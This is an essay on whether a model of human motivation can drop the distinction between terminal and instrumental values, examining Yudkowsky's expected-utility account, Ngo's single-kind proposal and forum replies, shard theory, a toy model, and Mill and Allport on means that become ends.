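# Whether a model of human motivation can do without the distinction between terminal and instrumental values

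## Ends, means and the tests that tell them apart

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person wants because they believe it will bring about something else they want. Pleasure is the usual example of a terminal value and money of an instrumental one. The distinction is at least as old as Plato and Aristotle, and economists, psychologists and computer scientists still rely on it. Philosophers often say "final value" or "end" instead of "terminal value". Many people also say "intrinsic value", and the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* treats "intrinsic" and "terminal" as synonyms, although they are different ideas.

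Some writers doubt that human motivation divides into terminal and instrumental values. On their view, all of a person's goals are of one kind. Goals develop from earlier goals and differ only in how firmly the person holds them, how easily another goal could replace them, and how much they govern the rest. Richard Ngo, an artificial intelligence researcher, has made a proposal of this sort. Whether such a model fits what people want and do is an open question, and answering it first requires a definition of the distinction and a way to detect it.

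### A chain of wants

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) follows a person setting out to buy chocolate. She puts her car keys in her pocket so that she can open the car door and drive to the supermarket, which sells chocolate. She wants chocolate because she likes it, and most people would end the explanation there.

Then, in Yudkowsky's story, she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the shop, and she takes the keys back out of her pocket. She no longer wants to drive or open car doors, but she still wants chocolate, so she phones for a chocolate pizza.

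Philosophers have long asked the same series of questions about goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them, which is perhaps simply good. The argument is that if each thing gets its goodness from the next, something at the end must be good in itself.

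The argument shows less when applied to wants. A person may stop answering because she has reached something she wants for its own sake, or because she has run out of answers. Yudkowsky himself thinks that people probably do not store the whole history of how their values arose. Someone would say "I just like it" in either case, so questioning alone cannot establish that a want is terminal.

### The expected-utility version

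English hides the difference, since "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" use the same verb. Yudkowsky therefore describes an idealised decision-maker for whom the two cannot blur. It needs a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function (a number for each outcome, saying how much the agent wants it) and a set of probabilities (the chance of each outcome, given each action). The expected utility of an action A is a sum over all outcomes O:

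EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

The agent takes the action for which this sum is highest.

In his example the sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utility of giving the injection is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and that of withholding it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The difference, 0.6, is the instrumental value of penicillin. The agent is given utilities only for the outcomes and uses them to compute the value of everything else.

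Yudkowsky also imagines an agent who differs only in believing that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure. He gives no figures for this case, but we can represent it by swapping the two probabilities. For comparison, the last line of the table keeps the original beliefs but supposes that the agent stops caring whether the sister lives.

| Case | U(lives) | U(dies) | EU(penicillin) | EU(no penicillin) |
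|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original beliefs | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Beliefs about penicillin reversed | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Original beliefs, no concern for the sister | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reversing the belief about penicillin changes the drug's instrumental value from +0.6 to −0.6 but doesn't change the value of the sister's life. Indifference to the sister removes penicillin's instrumental value, even if every belief about the drug stays the same. David Hume made this point in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he wrote that if we were totally indifferent to an end, we would be just as indifferent to the means.

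Other terminal values can outweigh a terminal value. Yudkowsky would withhold the penicillin if saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, but he denies that this makes her life a mere means to the planet's survival. The formalism treats "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" as a single outcome with its own very low utility.

Instrumental values do not appear in the simple version, because actions lead directly to outcomes. They return once the agent plans through intermediate steps. If some state B tends to lead to C however the agent reaches B, an agent who wants C can aim at B and avoid a lot of calculation. Yudkowsky treats an instrumental value as only a shortcut of this kind, to be dropped wherever B would not lead to C. Someone who wants to be inside her car so that she can drive it does not tear off the door with a steam shovel. He warns against supposing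 that instrumental values have "some strange life of their own", but advocates of a single-kind model think that in humans they very often do.

He does not claim that people work like his ideal agent. The human mind, he writes, "uses a rather ad-hoc system to keep track of its goals". "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different sorts of belief, even to someone who holds the first only because of the second. Working out which of one's values get their worth from others is an error-prone process he calls "cognitive archaeology". This is a large concession, because the formalism shows only that the distinction is coherent and that an agent could be built around it. Whether evolution built people that way is a separate, empirical question.

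The formalism does help answer one old argument, that everyone ultimately wants only their own satisfaction, because it separates the expected utility of an action from the outcomes the agent values. A mother pushes her son out of the path of a truck and dies. The cynic says she was pleasing herself, since she must have valued that choice above the others. But the ideal agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so the fact that she ranked this one highest doesn't show which outcome she valued. The obvious candidate is her son's survival.

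### Three contrasts that get mixed in

People who argue about ends and means tend to bring in three other distinctions: innate or acquired, early or late, and strong or weak. None of these matches the distinction between terminal and instrumental values.

Few people like black coffee at first, but those who learn to like it may end up drinking it purely for the taste. Their want is then both acquired and terminal. Wants that are both innate and instrumental are hard to find, because an instrumental want rests on a belief about what leads to what, and the want could be innate only if that belief were innate too.

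Age is no better guide. A two-year-old who drags a stool to the cupboard wants the stool for the sake of the biscuits, while a retired accountant who takes up birdwatching at sixty-five may want nothing from it except the birds. (Early is not the same as innate, either. Sexual desire owes a great deal to biology and arrives years after the stool.)

The strength of a want doesn't show whether it is terminal or instrumental. The wish to get penicillin to a dying sister is instrumental and about as strong as a want can be, whereas a preference for milk chocolate over dark is terminal and slight. Burdman (2025) argues in *Dimensions of Desire Strength* that desires can be stronger or weaker along several dimensions, none of them privileged, though he restricts the claim to things people want for their own sake. If he is right, anyone who builds a model that ranks all goals by strength has to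 specify which dimension they mean.

A critic of the single-kind model who cites hunger or the fear of death as plainly terminal may have shown only that these motives are innate and strong. If a supporter traces a cherished goal back to an earlier purpose, that shows where the goal came from, but it may still be terminal now.

### Korsgaard's two distinctions

The word "intrinsic" also causes confusion. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) separated two questions that philosophers had treated as one. The first is whether a person values a thing as an end or as a means. The second is whether the thing has its value in itself or gets it from another source. "Instrumental" is therefore properly contrasted with "final", and "intrinsic" with "extrinsic".

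*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) points out that people may value a keepsake for its connection to someone they care about, and value that connection in its own right. They are not using the keepsake to get anything, yet an object with the same shape, weight and colour would mean nothing to them. They value the keepsake for its own sake, and they do so because of its relations to other things.

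Rae Langton thinks Korsgaard's scheme needs another category. In Langton (2007), *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, a man called Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, so he does not value it as an end, but he does not value it for its effects either. Langton uses "instrumental" only for valuing a thing for its effects, which fits this section's opening definition and allows for valuing that is neither terminal nor instrumental. She also distinguishes what people value from what has value. Penicillin was useful for millennia before anyone knew it, and a child can love a worthless teddy bear for its own sake.

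Philosophers still dispute the standard examples of things whose final value depends on their history. Shelly Kagan offered the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), offered a dress of Princess Diana's. Tucker replies in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that such objects cannot have final value. The outcome hardly matters for a theory of motivation, because a collector can want the pen for its own sake even if he is wrong about its value.

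### Three tests

The definitions suggest three ways to find out which kind of want one is looking at.

One test of whether a want is instrumental is whether it depends on a belief about consequences. Suppose a man eats spinach because he thinks it is healthy and chocolate because he likes the taste. If he becomes convinced that spinach does nothing for his health, he has no reason to go on eating it. His want for chocolate doesn't depend on a belief of this kind. If he learns that chocolate is bad for him, he may give it up, but he will probably still want it, and the new belief has only set another want against the old one. Beliefs about what the thing is don't count for this test. He may stop wanting the bar if he discovers that it is really carob, but only because he never wanted carob.

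Another test is to offer a substitute. If kale or a pill would do the same for the man's health, he should be content to swap. With chocolate, he will accept something that tastes exactly the same but refuse something equally nourishing, which suggests that he wants the taste. The test is good at identifying what someone wants but less good at showing whether they want it as an end or as a means. Rudolph would refuse a perfect copy of his ring, though on Langton's account he does not value the ring as an end. A patient will also refuse any substitute for the only drug that cures their disease, even if they want the drug only as a means.

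The most direct test is to remove the end and see whether the want remains. In the belief test, the man still cares about his health but no longer thinks that spinach serves it. In this test, the link between means and end stays in place, but the person has achieved the end, can no longer achieve it, or has stopped wanting it. In the formula, the belief test changes P, and this test changes U when the person has stopped wanting the end. Psychologists run a version on rats by making a food unwanted and watching whether the rats still work for it.

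A want that lapses when the end it served is removed was instrumental. If the person keeps pursuing the thing, the want may have become terminal, it may have served a second end that nobody noticed, or the person may be acting from habit and not want the thing at all. Continued behaviour is therefore evidence of a want, but well short of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) records a related objection to the simplest theory of desire, which holds that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. On that theory, a woman who tends to stutter would desire to stutter.

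All three tests must also allow for things that people want both as ends and as means. Langton sees nothing that rules this out, and it is common. For example, a runner may enjoy running and also run for her health. If the run itself is worth 0.2 to her, good health is worth 1, and she thinks running raises her chance of good health by 0.3, then the run is worth 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5 in total. If she became convinced that running does nothing for her health, the run would be worth only 0.2, and she would run less, perhaps only on fine days.

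An observer might say her want is halfway between an end and a means, and count this as evidence for the single-kind model. But the in-between result came from adding two kinds of value together. Wants would come in degrees under either account, so finding that they do cannot decide between them.

### What "removing the distinction" could mean

Someone who proposes to drop the distinction might be making any of three claims, and an argument for one can leave the others untouched.

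The boldest objection to the distinction concerns justification. It is that nothing is good, or worth choosing, simply for its own sake. John Dewey held that the world keeps changing, so an end in one context is a means in another and a timeless list of ends is a mistake. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value is extrinsic. He thought that even if something had intrinsic value, we could not know it, so it could play no part in our reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that something may have intrinsic value even if we cannot know whether anything does, which seems right as far as it goes. There is also a practical problem, because without some distinction between ends and means it is hard to say what kind of disagreement people are having. When one person says that banning guns will reduce crime and another says that it will increase it, they share an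 end and disagree about facts, so evidence could in principle settle the dispute.

A different claim, which could well be true, is that the brain does not store ends and means separately or handle them by separate processes. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, whose view the encyclopedia's entry on desire describes, identifies desires with a single reward-based learning system that works through dopamine. But a shared mechanism would not make all wants behave alike. Even if the spinach eater and the chocolate eater use the same neurons, reading that spinach is useless could end the first one's want and leave the second one's unchanged.

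The remaining claim, about describing behaviour, is that one can predict what people will do from the strength of their goals, how replaceable those goals are and how much they influence one another, without labelling any goal terminal or instrumental. The three tests bear directly on this claim, since each concerns what a person will go on wanting when something changes. This is also where a single-kind model can most easily keep the old distinction under a new name, which it does if "replaceable" turns out to mean "would lapse if the person stopped believing that it served some further goal".

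## Richard Ngo's proposal to treat all goals as one kind

Ngo begins his argument by comparing goals to genes. He thinks that dividing human goals into means and ends is the same sort of mistake as dividing genes that way would be. A biologist who tried to do this from the standpoint of evolution would call genes instrumental if they gave an organism traits that help it reproduce, and terminal if organisms passed them down as ends in themselves.

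Ngo made the argument in a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, some time after November 2023. (One reply alludes to the upheaval on OpenAI's board that month.) The post is only a few paragraphs long, and he describes part of it as informal. Several commenters were sceptical, and their objections help show what a model with only one kind of goal would have to explain.

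### Why no gene is terminal

Oddly, the biologist's scheme works quite well. Some genes are so important for survival that they hardly ever change, such as those plants need for chlorophyll or animals need to make ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell. If the biologist labels these genes "terminal", she will predict, roughly correctly, that the other genes evolve in whatever ways best help to pass on the terminal ones.

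Ngo explains her success without terminal genes. The genes for chlorophyll look special because they are old and other genes depend on them. Later genes appeared in organisms that already used chlorophyll, so natural selection kept the ones that were compatible with it. Now almost any change to chlorophyll would break something else. Selection would favour a better replacement if one turned up, but it is very hard for evolution to reach one without breaking everything that depends on chlorophyll.

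If human goals are like this, a person could have a few goals that almost never change and many others that seem to serve those few, even though all of them are the same kind of goal.

One commenter objected to the biology, citing the view that Richard Dawkins popularized in *The Selfish Gene*. On that view, evolution does have something like cargo, and every gene is an example. A variant spreads if its effects lead to more copies of itself, and some variants, called gene drives, spread even at the expense of the organism's other genes. The commenter agreed that some genes are much better conserved than others, but denied that a species' evolution, treated as an agent, cares about preserving any of them.

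This seems right about genes, but it barely weakens Ngo's conclusion, because if every gene is its own cargo, genes are still all of one kind.

A bigger weakness of the analogy is that evolution has no beliefs. The spinach eater can stop wanting spinach as soon as his belief changes, but natural selection can't learn that a gene is useless and drop it. So the analogy can show how a goal might become hard to remove, but not that people's goals all respond to new information in the same way.

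### Goals that grow out of goals

In Ngo's account, people start life with some vague early values and develop strategies for achieving them. The strategies then "crystallise" into goals that people hold independently of the strategies' original purpose. These new goals lead to further strategies, some of which crystallise in turn. For example, a girl might work at mathematics to please her parents, join a mathematics club to help with the work, and at thirty care about both mathematics and the club, whatever her parents think.

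Ngo says that we can describe the result by asking which goals have "power over" which others and which are easiest to replace, but he doesn't define a measure of either. He still sees one use for the idea of a terminal goal, which is to describe people who have reshaped themselves to fit it. For example, a convert to utilitarianism, the view that one should always produce the greatest total well-being, might try to drop every commitment that doesn't serve that end. Ngo calls the distinction a self-fulfilling prophecy in such cases. He thereby implicitly concedes that a human mind can have sharply separated ends and means. The disagreement is then partly about how common such minds are and whether people have to work to become like that.

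A description of someone's goals doesn't settle what they should do when the goals conflict. If some goals are terminal, the person should do whatever serves those best. Ngo tentatively suggests looking instead for bargains that serve each goal better, and especially developing new goals that keep the most important parts of the old ones. Someone torn between playing music and earning a steady income might train as a sound engineer, and in time come to care about doing that well.

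He contrasts this with a picture he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an agent first spends a long time gathering resources and then converts them into whatever it values. An agent that cared about scale might collect galaxies for aeons before using any of them. Ngo accepts that the distinction between ends and means doesn't strictly imply two phases, but he expects people who take the distinction seriously to end up believing in them. In his own view, people construct their values while gathering resources, and the later values can be richer than the ones they began with.

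A commenter replied that this might be true and still be regrettable. A small research nonprofit that grows into a huge corporation will acquire new goals, such as profit, good publicity and beating its rivals. The commenter argued that if the founders could press a button to prevent this drift without any downside, they should surely press it. The commenter therefore suspected that Bostrom's picture describes what agents approach as they become more rational, even if people are not like that now. This is mainly an argument about what people should want, and it does not dispute Ngo's description of ordinary people. The commenter agreed that gaining resources and acquiring values go together.

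Another reply questioned whether the deepest goals are the most stable. They may be within one person's life, but across a population, instrumental goals could easily vary less than terminal ones. Competition pushes people towards the same means, such as money and allies, but leaves their ends free to vary. Someone who looked for terminal values by finding the goals that differ least between people would therefore pick out instrumental ones.

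### Has he restated the distinction?

One commenter asked Ngo what he thought a distinction between instrumental and terminal goals would mean, since he seemed to have just described one. Another made the same objection from their own experience. They could keep asking themselves why they were writing until they reached something like a sense that the thing was beautiful, with no further reason behind it, and they called that terminal. They could replace many of the actions that served it and still want beauty or understanding. The commenter admitted that writing was partly a means and partly an end for them.

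Ngo could describe all this in his own terms by saying that the wish for beauty has power over the writing, and that the writing is easier to replace. At any single moment, then, his terms and the classical ones may describe the same facts. But Ngo also expects that someone who writes for twenty years in pursuit of beauty will find the writing increasingly hard to give up. The classical distinction neither implies this nor rules it out.

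Another reply was that some goals can be mistaken. The spinach eater's goal may rest on an error that someone who knows more could correct. A liking for a taste involves no comparable error, though a person's tastes may conflict with each other. A single-kind model needs some way to express this difference. Replaceability isn't enough, because the patient accepts no substitute for the only effective drug, yet her goal could also rest on an error. Ngo's two measures alone don't seem able to distinguish her goal from a taste.

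John Wentworth and David Lorell take the opposite view to Ngo's in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals* (2025). They imagine a person whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, she doesn't mind if the oven melts or the leftover eggs smash. She needs cocoa powder, but only for the cake, so a way of getting it that melted the oven beforehand would be no use to her. Everything else the cake requires therefore limits how she can pursue the cocoa, and a goal of getting cocoa for its own sake would have no such limits. If this is correct, one can look for the difference between terminal and instrumental goals in how a person pursues them, even while an instrumental goal still serves its purpose.

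The example concerns an idealised agent, as Yudkowsky's does, but Ngo's claim is about people. People sometimes pursue a means so hard that they damage the end it was meant to serve. For example, someone might work such long hours to support a family that the family falls apart. A supporter of Ngo would expect this, because on his account the work has become a goal that motivates the person on its own.

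### Employees who cannot be dismissed

In the most developed alternative in the thread, a mind is like an organisation. One person or a small group starts it and hires people to help, who hire others in turn, until there are six layers of middle management. Evolution and learning from reward supply the first goals, and later goals are added to serve them. When a subgoal stops being useful, the person usually drops it, as an employer might dismiss someone. Some subgoals are "sticky", however, just as employees can be difficult to fire and the staff culture of a large organisation may come to constrain its leaders.

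The comparison also allows for founders to retire or lose their jobs. The commenter's example is someone who has cared about honesty since childhood and takes a job that rewards lying. After some moral reasoning, they decide that honesty was only ever a means, and they begin to deceive people for the greater good, ignoring their conscience. They have demoted a goal they once held for its own sake. Ngo's post describes means that become ends, but a complete account would also need to include demotion.

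Another commenter in the thread suggested that sticky subgoals don't have to stay sticky, and gave the example of American business in the 1970s. Critics accused managers of running companies for their own comfort, and economists proposed paying executives in shares so that their interests would match the owners'. The commenter thought human values could work similarly. Our ultimate values would come from philosophical reflection, and we would gradually get better at keeping everything else subordinate to them.

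Ngo himself used the employee comparison in a later reply to a commenter, who had argued that creating a new goal is always bad for a person's existing goals and had doubted that new goals make planning easier. Ngo answered that new goals aren't purely bad for old ones, any more than new employees are purely bad for existing staff. His premise was that a person can't create a goal without making it "terminal" in some sense, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture.

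This goes further than the original post, where strategies crystallised into goals, which suggests a gradual change. In the reply, every new goal has a little independence from the start. Taken literally, that means Yudkowsky's chocolate buyer wants, very slightly, to have her keys in her pocket for its own sake. This would be hard to disprove, since the want could be too weak to detect.

### Managed and unmanaged goals

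*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a reply to Ngo by a writer who goes by plex, classifies goals by how much other goals control them, rather than as terminal or instrumental. If you want caffeine and decide on coffee, but the coffee machine is broken, you might settle for tea. It would be a nuisance if the part of your mind that had been organising the coffee kept pushing you to walk to a café. Plex thinks that minds have developed ways to prevent this, by confining such a process to a narrow task, keeping some options out of consideration and weakening it when it interferes with the goal it is meant to serve. A goal is managed to the extent that other goals constrain it in these ways. A fully unmanaged goal is one that nothing else in the mind can easily reshape.

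According to plex, a mind that manages its processes closely may have to block a large set of useful thoughts to rule out a much smaller set of unwanted actions. The alternative is to trust processes that already favour honesty and cooperation and so need little control.

Plex says that goals lie on a spectrum "with something vaguely bimodal going on", meaning that most goals seem to cluster towards one end or the other. This is a personal impression, not backed by measurements. If goals do form two clusters, "terminal" and "instrumental" would work as names for them, even if a few goals fell in between.

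Some people who discussed *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* doubted that human minds contain subordinate agents at all. A commenter who had worked in computational cognitive neuroscience for a couple of decades argued that planning takes up the brain's "global workspace", a set of tightly connected higher areas, and that people can only do one piece of planning at a time, so goals take turns. Goals also compete in parallel, but only in that different prospects call up different expectations of reward. Someone about to post a comment online may feel drawn to it by the memory of praise and put off by the memory of criticism, but neither feeling does any planning.

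Another participant was unconvinced and described staying up late. They had two motives to sleep, which were that they were tired and that tomorrow needed to go well, and one motive to stay up, which was that sleep would bring tomorrow. These felt like separate voters with conflicting aims. The word "managed" also drew complaints, since a process may be useful to a larger goal simply because the useful processes survived, with nothing supervising it. Goals might also constrain one another in a circle, with none at the top.

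None of this counts against a single-kind model. Ngo's descriptive claim doesn't require goals to be little agents, and a circle of goals with none at the top would fit it well. But the phrase "power over" is ambiguous. It could mean that one goal provides the reason for another, or that it overrides the other when the two conflict. A smoker may give in to cravings every day for years despite wanting to be healthy, but they don't want to be healthy for the sake of smoking.

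### Shard theory

Neither Ngo nor plex explains in detail how the brain would turn a strategy into a goal. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, offers a mechanism. Their example is a baby who likes juice. The sweet taste acts as a reward and strengthens whatever the baby was doing just before, such as grabbing the pouch. Later it strengthens crawling towards the pouch, and then thinking about where the pouch might be. Each of these becomes a response to certain situations. A "shard" is a set of such responses, and the theory holds that a person's values consist of shards, each influencing decisions in the contexts that activate it.

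This theory also treats all goals as one kind. Reward strengthens both the liking for juice pouches and the habit of searching for them, and the theory doesn't put them in separate categories. It implies, too, that the order of a person's experiences can greatly affect what they end up valuing.

Pope and Turner estimated that most shards pursue goals only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat does. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Ngo objected to the claim that shards are "just" collections of smaller shards. The idea appealed to him because it allowed for a gradual range from simple rules of thumb to full agents that plan for consequences, with the complex ones arising from combinations of the simple. He noted that this was an old idea and that Marvin Minsky had described intelligence similarly in *The Society of Mind*.

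The main criticism of shard theory as an account of humans is that it describes learning from rewards but neglects other kinds of learning and says too little about deliberate thought. A person may reach for juice because of past rewards, but a conscious decision to diet can interrupt the reach. People also learn a great deal by imitation and from what others tell them, and critics who know the psychology and neuroscience think most of the ideas behind our long-term plans come from these sources. The same critics point out that conscious plans often fail, as they do when people struggle to diet, so the theory still captures something real about cravings and habits.

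Sudden changes of mind are the clearest problem. Suppose an argument persuades a lifelong pork eater that pigs are sentient. He may stop eating pork that week because he has always been against killing. His new belief, combined with that old value, can explain the change. It is harder to explain why someone would read a few books on utilitarianism and stop giving to the local charity she has supported for decades. If values get their strength from past reinforcement, her new principle should be far too weak to override the old commitment. Ngo's model faces the same difficulty, since the older goal has had much longer to become entrenched.

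Innate traits also affect which values develop. A dog that grows up in the same house as a child does not come to value what the child values, though it learns from reward in much the same way. Political attitudes are partly heritable, even though no gene could contain the concept of a political party. Defenders of shard theory accept this, and suggest that genes act indirectly by affecting how the brain learns. But any theory that derives later values from earlier ones must include an account of how much is innate.

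### Four predictions

The four predictions below are a reconstruction, because Ngo doesn't list any. They treat his account as a full model of human motivation, which is more than he claims for it.

The practice prediction says that people who pursue a means for long enough come to value it for itself. Crystallisation implies this, unless crystallisation happens only under special conditions, which the model then has to state.

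The history prediction is that, apart from a few early values, whatever a person now values for itself once served an earlier goal. A large class of clear exceptions would count against this prediction, but a single one wouldn't matter much.

One commenter in the thread raised an obvious problem with both of these predictions. "There are lots of jobs that people don't grow to love doing," they wrote, and there are also "lots of things that people love doing after only trying them once", where people had no particular purpose in trying them. The commenter accepted that Ngo's account fitted some of their own values, mostly from childhood, and granted that it might be unfair to read it as a full model. Ngo explicitly keeps some early values that no strategy produced, so loving something at the first try is consistent with his account if it expresses one of those values.

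The persistence prediction is that a goal that began as a means can survive the loss of its original purpose. It is by far the easiest prediction to satisfy, because it requires only that this can happen. It is also compatible with the classical distinction if people can acquire terminal values, since someone who believes in two kinds of value can say that the goal was instrumental and has become terminal. But they can't also claim that people always drop a means when it stops leading anywhere useful, as Yudkowsky's ideal agent does.

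Finally, the continuum prediction is that goals vary by degree between means and end, with no sharp gap. Both accounts can explain mixed wants such as the runner's, so evidence for this prediction has to come from how goals are distributed. If goals instead form two clusters with few in between, as plex suspects, that would count against the prediction.

### A toy model

The following model is an illustration and doesn't come from Ngo. It gives each goal a total strength made of two parts:

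total strength = own strength + borrowed strength

Borrowed strength comes from the other goals that this one serves, and it disappears when those goals stop mattering or when the person stops believing that this one serves them. Own strength remains. Crystallisation is a rule for how own strength grows:

own strength next year = own strength this year + 0.1 × borrowed strength

Suppose a girl takes up mathematics to win her parents' approval, and her goal of doing mathematics borrows a strength of 5 from her goal of winning approval. Each year the mathematics goal also gains 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 of its own, so after five years it has 2.5 of its own and 7.5 in total. If she then stops caring about her parents' approval, the borrowed 5 disappears and the 2.5 stays, so she carries on with mathematics but with less energy.

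A job that borrows 8 from the pay gains 0.8 of its own each year, reaching 8 after ten years. An activity that serves no other goal borrows nothing, so it stays at 0.

| Goal | Borrowed | Years | Own strength | Total | Total if the original purpose goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, for approval | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| A job, for pay | 8 | 10 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| An activity that serves nothing | 0 | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

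The example illustrates all four predictions. A means gains strength of its own with practice and keeps it when its original purpose is gone. A goal must borrow strength before it gains any of its own. The share of a goal's strength that is its own rises smoothly, reaching one third after five years and one half after ten, regardless of how much it borrows. The mathematics can also lend strength to other goals. If the girl joins a club for the sake of the mathematics, the club can keep borrowing strength from it after her parents no longer play a part in her motivation.

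Setting the growth rate to zero restores the classical distinction. Mathematics then has a strength of 5 while approval matters and 0 afterwards, and only values that started with own strength ever have any. But even when the growth rate is above zero, the model needs two numbers for each goal, and these correspond closely to how much a person wants something for itself and how much as a means. The commenter who thought that Ngo had restated the distinction therefore has a point. In this version, at least, Ngo adds the rule by which one number makes the other grow.

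The rule also implies, implausibly, that someone who has done a dull job for ten years, only for the money, cares about it for its own sake more than three times as much as the girl cares about mathematics. The growth rate could instead vary, so that people quickly come to value pleasant work for its own sake but barely come to value tedious work that way. The model would then fit far more jobs, but its user would have to specify in advance which work a person finds pleasant, and finding work pleasant is already close to valuing it for its own sake.

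The model has even more trouble explaining how someone could love an activity after trying it once. Suppose somebody goes climbing one Saturday out of curiosity, and climbing borrows 5 from the curiosity for that day. By evening it has gained 0.1 × 5 ÷ 365, or about 0.0014, of its own. If she comes home in love with climbing, the strength must have come from somewhere else. The natural repair is to count the makings of that love among her early values. The model already allows for such values, since approval needed some strength of its own before it could lend any to mathematics. But if anyone may add an early value whenever a person turns out to love something new, the history prediction can never fail. To test it, a supporter of the model would have to list the early values beforehand and keep the list short.

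## The miser, the sailor and the student: means that outlast their purpose

The philosopher John Stuart Mill suggested before Ngo did that a means can turn into an end. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he used the idea to defend his claim that people desire only happiness as an end. Critics objected that people also desire money and virtue. Mill accepted that many people want both for their own sake, and tried to explain how this happens.

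Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People want it for what it will buy, but they come to associate it so strongly with those things that many end up wanting the money itself. As evidence, he observed that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires it could satisfy fade. He thought much the same of power and fame, though these also seem to give some immediate pleasure. Virtue, too, starts as a way to get pleasure and avoid pain, and a person may come to love it without expecting anything more from it.

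By then, according to Mill, the money or the virtue has become part of the person's happiness. Having it makes him happy and failing to get it makes him unhappy, so happiness is still the only end. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore saw a "naked and glaring contradiction" in this view. If people desire money in and for itself, they desire something besides pleasure. Moore has a point, because Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and money is neither. But Mill could be wrong about what happiness includes and still be right that association turns means into ends.

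Mill's explanation needs the distinction between terminal and instrumental values. He says that nobody desires a thing for itself until it has become part of their happiness, so whatever a person wants at a given time is a means, a part of happiness, or both. Association only changes whether a thing is wanted as a means or as a part of happiness.

Mill also described how habit can keep people doing something after their original motive has gone, sometimes without their noticing and sometimes against their considered preference. A pensioner who still saves a tenth of his income may love money, or he may save only because he has done it every month since he was twenty. Mill's account suggests checking whether the growing balance gives him any pleasure.

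### Allport's sailor

Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, built a general theory of adult motivation on cases like these. Allport, a personality psychologist, was arguing against colleagues who traced every adult motive to a few inborn ones. William McDougall, for example, thought that a collector of bric-a-brac, a kindly philanthropist and a mother of many children all got their energy from the parental instinct. Allport agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and that one could in principle trace them all back to infancy. But he argued that they no longer depend on those origins, just as a grown tree no longer feeds on its seed. He called this independence functional autonomy.

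He credited the psychologist Robert Woodworth with a version of the idea. In *Dynamic Psychology* (1918), Woodworth distinguished mechanisms, which are ways of getting something done, from drives, which set mechanisms going. Reaching a distant goal takes many preparatory steps, and Woodworth held that a step could in time become a drive. He wrote that once the activity has started, "the means to the end becomes an object of interest on its own account".

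Wilhelm Wundt had described something slightly different in 1886 under the name "heterogony of ends". Acting on one motive leads to experiences that create others. For example, a woman goes to an exhibition because a friend has invited her, sees a painting and wants to buy it. Her wish to please the friend led her to the painting, but it didn't turn into a love of the painting.

Allport's best-known example is a man who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, yet he craves the sea, and the craving may even grow the longer he is away from it. Allport's miser learned thrift when he was poor and becomes more miserly after the need has passed. A student takes a subject because the college requires it, because it pleases his parents or because the class meets at a convenient hour, and ends up absorbed in it for life. Allport presents these as familiar types of people and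 offers no case histories.

His most developed example is a woman who has a child unwillingly. She looks after it because she fears the law and her neighbours' criticism, because she does every job well, and perhaps because she hopes for support in old age. With practice the burden becomes a joy. Later the son turns out to be a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours now blame her for indulging him, but she sticks by him.

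Of these examples, hers comes closest to passing the test of removing the end. Her original reasons have disappeared, and some of them now count against helping him. The obvious alternative explanation is that her love is an innate response that took weeks of contact with the baby to appear, rather than a means that became an end.

The miser is a weaker example, because money never stops being useful to him. If he remembers being hungry, he may be saving against hunger, however unlikely it now is. The sailor no longer needs his wages, but life at sea probably also gave him things he liked at the time, such as company and open air, and he may miss those. Wundt's idea fits the student at least as well as Woodworth's does. The student may have followed his parents' wishes into a subject he would have enjoyed whatever his reason for taking it.

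### Rats, fears and unfinished tasks

Allport knew that anecdotes would not be enough, so he added nine kinds of evidence, most of it from experiments and clinics. To fully support his theory, evidence should show something that began as a means, has lost its original purpose, and is still wanted. Very little of his evidence meets all three conditions.

Several of the experiments used rats. Some rats learned a task only when hungry but often performed it later when full. Others had learned a long, difficult route to a goal and kept using it for a time after learning a short, easy one. In another study, an experimenter put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean them. A month after the experiment began, the irritation was no longer visible under a microscope, but the rats still made a very large number of cleaning movements.

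These results show behaviour outlasting its reason, but they don't show that the rats wanted to scratch or to take the long way round. A rat on the long route presumably still wants what is at the end of it. Allport counted as evidence a mollusc that burrows and reappears with the tides and keeps the same timetable for several days in a laboratory. The doubt is even stronger in that case, because few people would say that the mollusc values keeping to the timetable.

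Allport also cited industrial research in which workers sped up when offered special incentives and kept up the pace after the incentives ended. He himself called this a habit. The workers may also have hoped the bonus would return, or worried about how slowing down would look.

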